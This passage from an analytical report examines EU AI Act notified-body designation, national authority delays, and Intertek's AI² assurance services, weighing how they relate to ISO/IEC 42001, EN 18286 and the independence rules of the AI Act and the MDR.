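| AIH 0101 | Symbolic AI, expert systems, search and optimisation | Moderate: rule-based decision support |
| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models | Growing: software that drafts radiology reports |
| AIH 0205 | Systems that learn from their environment | Limited to devices of this kind |
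| AIH 0401 | Other emerging techniques, including agentic AI | Low at first |
| AIB 0201 to 0203 | Remote identification, biometric categorisation, emotion recognition | Low |

Semko would need AIP 0106 for radio equipment. Intertek Italia would need AIP 0105 for explosive atmospheres, AIP 0109 for protective equipment and AIP 0110 for gas appliances.

A notified body may need more technique codes as products change. Suppose a body is designated only for image analysis, and the maker of the chest-scan program adds a language model that writes the radiologist's report. The body would also need AIH 0301 to assess the new function, and it would have to repeat the application and notification procedures to extend its scope. The wording of that code in the Official Journal covers all generative AI. Osborne Clarke's version has the narrower phrase "single modality generative AI systems", which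 would seem to exclude a model that works with both images and text, so bodies should use the official wording.

### How far designation has got

It is unconfirmed whether NANDO lists any body under the AI Act yet. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* reports that DEKRA, a German testing group, is the first body accredited to audit high-risk biometric systems under the Act. Its headline overstates this accreditation by calling DEKRA the first to certify such systems. A company can be accredited for months before its notification appears in NANDO, as Intertek's battery case showed. BriefGlance is an aggregator, so its account needs confirmation from DEKRA or the German authorities.

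A notified body needs an authority to apply to, and many countries have been late in appointing one. The deadline was 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study on the website AI-Regulation.com, found that a week before the deadline, 13 of the 27 member states, including Sweden, had not publicly announced their authorities. The study attributed the delays to disputes over which agency should get which powers, slow legislation and domestic politics.

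Progress since then has been modest. By 17 June 2026, nine states had designated both their notifying and their market surveillance authorities, twelve had taken some steps and six had appointed nobody, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a guide to the Act. Sweden was among the twelve. Its government had proposed the accreditation body Swedac and the Medical Products Agency as notifying authorities but had not yet appointed them, and whether it has done so since is unconfirmed. Italy had made the Agency for Digital Italy a notifying authority under a law that took effect in October 2025. On this evidence, Intertek Italia had an authority to apply to, while the group's Swedish medical company, which assesses products much more likely to contain high-risk AI, did not.

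The Omnibus could reduce the delay for some bodies. Under Article 28(9), the authority that designates bodies under a product law also handles the single application, unless the country chooses another authority. A notified body for medical devices could then deal with the authority it already knows. But this applies only if the MDR provides for a single application, so it may not help Intertek's company at present.

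The trade publication Medtech Insight reported in *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* that notified bodies were concerned about obstacles to designation and that some states were behind in appointing the responsible authorities. It also said that bottlenecks could slow down new medical devices.

Notified bodies already assess medical AI under existing law. BSI, the British standards and certification group, had completed more than 50 reviews of AI systems under the MDR and the in vitro diagnostics regulation by September 2025, according to its marketing brochure *Building trust in AI* (2025). The products ranged from MRI technology to dental software, and the manufacturers operated in more than 15 countries. BSI was also working towards designation under the AI Act. The brochure does not give the number of products that failed or explain how closely the assessors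 examined the AI.

BSI carried out these reviews under medical device law, so they do not show that the products would meet the AI Act. BSI could still use the experience as evidence of competence under Article 31. Intertek's medical company can do the same kind of work under its existing designation, but the number of AI devices it has reviewed is unconfirmed.

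## What Intertek sells and says about the AI Act

Intertek does not need a designation to sell help with the AI Act. In June 2025 it launched AI², a programme with four modules: Governed AI (risk management and compliance), Transparent AI (documentation and explainability), Secure AI (cybersecurity) and Safe AI (testing of performance, data and bias) (Intertek, 2025). Intertek calls it "the world's first independent end-to-end AI assurance programme", but the launch announcement did not compare it with rivals' services.

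AI²'s services for the Act are all readiness services, meaning commercial training, gap analysis or assessment that prepares a company for a law but has no legal effect under it. Customers could easily miss that the services have no legal effect, because one is called "AI² High-Risk Assessment" and the Act also requires an assessment of high-risk AI.

### The service table

Intertek's AI² web page sets out the programme in a table with four stages, from planning to certification. These are the rows that matter most for the Act:

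| Row | Planning | Training and preparation | Assessment | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI | High-risk gap analysis | Training on the AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act; help with the technical file | AI² High-Risk Assessment | Empty |
| Limited-risk AI | Transparency gap analysis | Training on the AI Act; help with the technical file | AI² Transparency Assessment | Empty |
| Generative AI | Regulatory screening; gap analysis against the EU code of practice | Training on the AI Act; help with the technical file | Assessment against the code; red teaming | Empty |
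| Industrial machinery | Regulatory screening; Machinery Regulation gap analysis | Training on the Machinery Regulation; help with the technical file | AI² High-Risk Assessment | Empty |
| Medical devices | Regulatory screening; high-risk gap analysis | Training on the AI Act and MDR; help with the technical file | AI² High-Risk Assessment | Empty |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Gap analysis | Courses for beginners, implementers and auditors | Empty | ISO/IEC 42001 certification |

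For high-risk AI, Intertek compares a company's current practices with the Act's requirements, trains its staff, helps it prepare the technical file and then assesses the system. The certification cell is correctly empty because only a notified body can issue a certificate with legal effect, and no Intertek company is known to hold a designation under the Act.

"Limited-risk" is a common label for systems such as chatbots, whose providers mainly have to tell people they are dealing with a machine. The Act requires no conformity assessment for these systems, so Intertek would have no legal certificate to offer for them even if it were a notified body under the Act.

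The same is true of general-purpose AI, which the table covers in its row on generative AI. Intertek checks developers' practices against the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, and offers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these developers, and notified bodies have no role in that supervision.

In the machinery row, the gap analysis and training concern the Machinery Regulation, while the assessment is named after the AI Act's high-risk category. Combining the two laws made more sense before the Omnibus moved machinery to Section B. Until the Commission adopts its delegated acts on AI in machinery, an assessment can only be based on what those acts are expected to require.

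The medical row is nearly the same as the high-risk row but adds training on the MDR. The group does have a company that can issue legally required certificates for medical devices, notified body 2862 in Sweden, but the table does not include it.

Two more rows, on consumer electronics and information technology, end with an "Independent Performance Validation", apparently in the certification column. This is Intertek's own service and has no status under the Act.

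The latest dated item on the page is a blog post of 19 May 2026, two months before the Omnibus took effect, and nothing in the table reflects the amendment. It is unconfirmed whether Intertek has revised the page since. Intertek's *Aligning AI Transparency and Safety Requirements with MDR Processes* (2025), an article by Wayne Stewart, the group's vice president for connected devices and AI, also uses the old timetable. It gives 1 August 2027 as the start of the AI duties for medical devices, about a year earlier than the date that now applies.

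### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including leadership, risk management and internal controls. Intertek (2025) announced on 30 July that JAS-ANZ, the accreditation body of Australia and New Zealand, had accredited it to certify companies to this standard worldwide. Intertek did not name the legal entity that holds the accreditation in the announcement.

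A British accreditation appears to have taken longer. In September 2025, UKAS listed Intertek Certification Ltd among seven bodies close to completing its pilot for ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* page reports that the pilot has since ended successfully, but UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for the company, dated 30 October, covers eleven types of management system and does not include AI. The reason is unconfirmed. BSI, also one of the seven, is accredited for the standard by both UKAS and the Dutch accreditation body RvA.

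An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from any issuer does not show that a product complies with the AI Act. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the auditor certifies the management system. The maker of the chest-scan program could have clear policies, trained staff and a good risk register, and still sell a program that misses tumours in older patients because too few of them were in the training data. Under the Act, a notified body would also have to examine the program's documentation.

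An AI² High-Risk Assessment comes closer, because Intertek examines the AI system itself. Its testers can check data quality, look for bias between patient groups and measure how well the program performs on poor-quality images. The maker could put the results in its technical file. But Intertek does this work under a private contract, and the notified body would still have to reach its own decision.

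The assessment may be more useful to companies that do not need a notified body. Under the Act, a provider of software that sorts CVs assesses its own product, so a private assessment could be the only outside check before the software goes on sale. The provider would still sign the declaration of conformity and be responsible for it.

### What EN 18286 might add

EN 18286 is a European standard for the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires from providers of high-risk AI. In a March 2026 webinar, when EN 18286 was still a draft, BSI (2026) said that it focuses on products, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers governance across an organisation. BSI called EN 18286 the first harmonised standard for Article 17, "providing presumption of conformity".

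That description was premature for a draft, and it is unconfirmed whether the Commission has since cited the finished standard in the Official Journal. Intertek has already added an offer to its AI² page to assess companies against EN 18286 as well as ISO/IEC 42001.

Once EN 18286 is cited, it could make it easier for a notified body to review a quality system. If the chest-scan maker built its system to the standard, the body would mainly have to check that the maker had applied it properly. The presumption of conformity would come from applying the standard, so the maker would not need to buy a certificate from Intertek to get it.

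EN 18286 covers only the quality system, so a manufacturer could not avoid a notified body by applying that standard alone.

### Can the group advise and assess?

The service table lists help with a technical file alongside an assessment under the same brand. That help would become a legal problem if an Intertek notified body later examined the file, because Article 31(5) of the AI Act restricts consultancy by notified bodies.

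The AI² team could help the chest-scan maker explain how it selected its training scans, and Intertek's Swedish medical company could then have to judge whether the explanation is good enough. A refusal would reflect badly on colleagues elsewhere in the group and might lose the group a client for both services, so even a conscientious assessor would be under some pressure to approve the file.

Intertek could reply that its notified bodies are separate companies. If another subsidiary gives the advice, the notified body has not acted as a consultant, and its managers and assessors can stay out of AI². The group could also refuse to assess any product whose maker has bought its advice.

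The wording of the AI Act partly supports this reply. Article 31(5) names the body, its top management and its assessors, but not its parent or sister companies. On a literal reading, a separate company with its own managers and assessors could comply. But the ban on "any activity" that might conflict with independence is broad, and a notifying authority could still object if, for example, the notified body's managers earned bonuses from AI² sales.

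The MDR is stricter. Its Annex VII applies the independence requirements both to the notified body and to any larger organisation it belongs to. The body may not offer consultancy to a manufacturer on the design, construction, marketing or maintenance of devices or processes under assessment, and it may not have links to an organisation that does. The body may offer general training that is not specific to a client.

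Having separate companies is therefore not enough for Intertek's medical body, which would assess AI as part of its MDR work. The client-level safeguard is more convincing. The ban covers devices and processes "under assessment", so the group could probably help with the file for a device that another notified body will assess. This still carries some risk, because the MDR also bars consultancy to the manufacturer's suppliers and commercial competitors.

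Some services in the table are riskier than others. An open course on the AI Act should fit the exception for training. A gap analysis is harder to classify. A list of missing documents might be acceptable, but Intertek also promises customers "a clear action plan", which is closer to advice. Helping to write the technical file creates the clearest conflict if body 2862 will examine it.

Intertek's only known public statement about separating consulting from certification in connection with AI is a note at the end of its ISO/IEC 42001 announcement. Intertek wrote that its assurance business does not provide consulting for management systems certification, and that any consulting by the group is "separated and independent from testing and certification activities". The note does not explain how the group separates them, and it does not mention notified bodies. No policy covering both AI² and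 the notified bodies has been confirmed.

To be designated in 2020, the medical company must have satisfied the Swedish authority that it was independent. Intertek launched AI² five years later, so the authority could not have considered the programme then, though it may have done so since.

When Intertek announced the German company's machinery accreditation, it said that "Intertek Germany" and the global network were ready to provide "comprehensive compliance solutions". It also offered guidance on AI and gap analyses of customers' safety concepts and technical documentation, but did not specify which company would give this advice. If the German company does, Intertek cannot argue that separate companies handle advice and assessment, and the only remaining safeguard is at the level of individual clients.

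Stewart's article on medical devices has a similar omission. It explains that one notified body could review the documentation for both the MDR and the AI Act, and invites readers to book a gap assessment with Intertek, but doesn't warn them that buying advice might prevent an Intertek company from assessing the device later. A manufacturer that may want such an assessment should ask body 2862 for a written answer on this before buying help with its file.

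### The medical company's letter to the Swedish government

Intertek Medical Notified Body's *Remissvar* (2026), dated 4 May, responds to a consultation on the pending MDR reform, which could move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act. The company welcomed the aim of making the rules more efficient and predictable, but warned that the changes taken together risk gradually shifting oversight from proactive to reactive, so that problems are discovered only after patients have been harmed.

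Under the proposed changes, notified bodies would sample less technical documentation and carry out fewer annual and unannounced audits. Manufacturers would no longer have to publish instructions for use on their websites, and some implants would lose their patient cards. The company accepted that efficiency could justify each change separately. But it argued that together they would leave fewer checks before and during sale, making the system depend more on information from devices in use. It also argued that notified bodies need proper access to incident reports in EUDAMED, the EU's medical device database.

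The company also objected to proposed fee reductions for small manufacturers. It said small and medium-sized companies make up about 90% of the sector. It warned that fees below cost could make small and medium-sized notified bodies unsustainable, because they have to pay for expertise and infrastructure whatever they charge.

The company has a commercial interest in both points, since it earns money from audits and would bear the fee cuts. It gave no figures for how many audits would disappear or how much income it would lose. The point about incident data is stronger than the one about fees because it does not depend on the company's finances. An assessor who cannot see reports of failures will find it harder to spot a pattern in them.

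The Commission argues that the MDR has made certification too slow, costly and unpredictable, which can delay new devices and lead manufacturers to withdraw old ones. Small companies are affected most because they have fewer sales to spread the cost over. The 90% figure therefore supports the Commission's case for lower fees as well as the company's concern about lost income. Patients can be harmed when a device never reaches them or when nobody has checked it properly, and the letter does not estimate how these risks compare.

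The letter does not discuss AI, but its argument about data from devices in use would apply well to the chest-scan program, which might become less accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner. The company also took no position on moving medical devices to Section B, although the move would affect its prospects under the AI Act.

### Public statements on designation

Intertek has made no known public statement that any of its companies has applied or plans to apply for designation under the AI Act. The closest is in Stewart's article, where Intertek told manufacturers that the same notified body would review their documentation once, "if designated for both frameworks". Stewart did not say whether Intertek's medical company would seek the AI Act designation.

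In the *Chief Executive Officer's letter* in the 2025 annual report, André Lacroix gave AI² one paragraph and repeated the "world's first" claim. He named AI-driven devices among the new technologies that increase the need for testing and certification, but did not discuss the AI Act or designation. Intertek also offers recorded webinars on the AI Act and on AI in machinery, and a white paper on AI quality assurance. In describing all three, Intertek promises help with preparation but does not mention a designation.

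BSI has said publicly that its evaluation for designation is under way. Intertek has made no such statement, which is modest evidence that it has not reached the same stage, because the group announced its battery and machinery accreditations without waiting for the notifications. But the group made those announcements after accreditation, so an Intertek company could have applied under the AI Act without the group announcing it.
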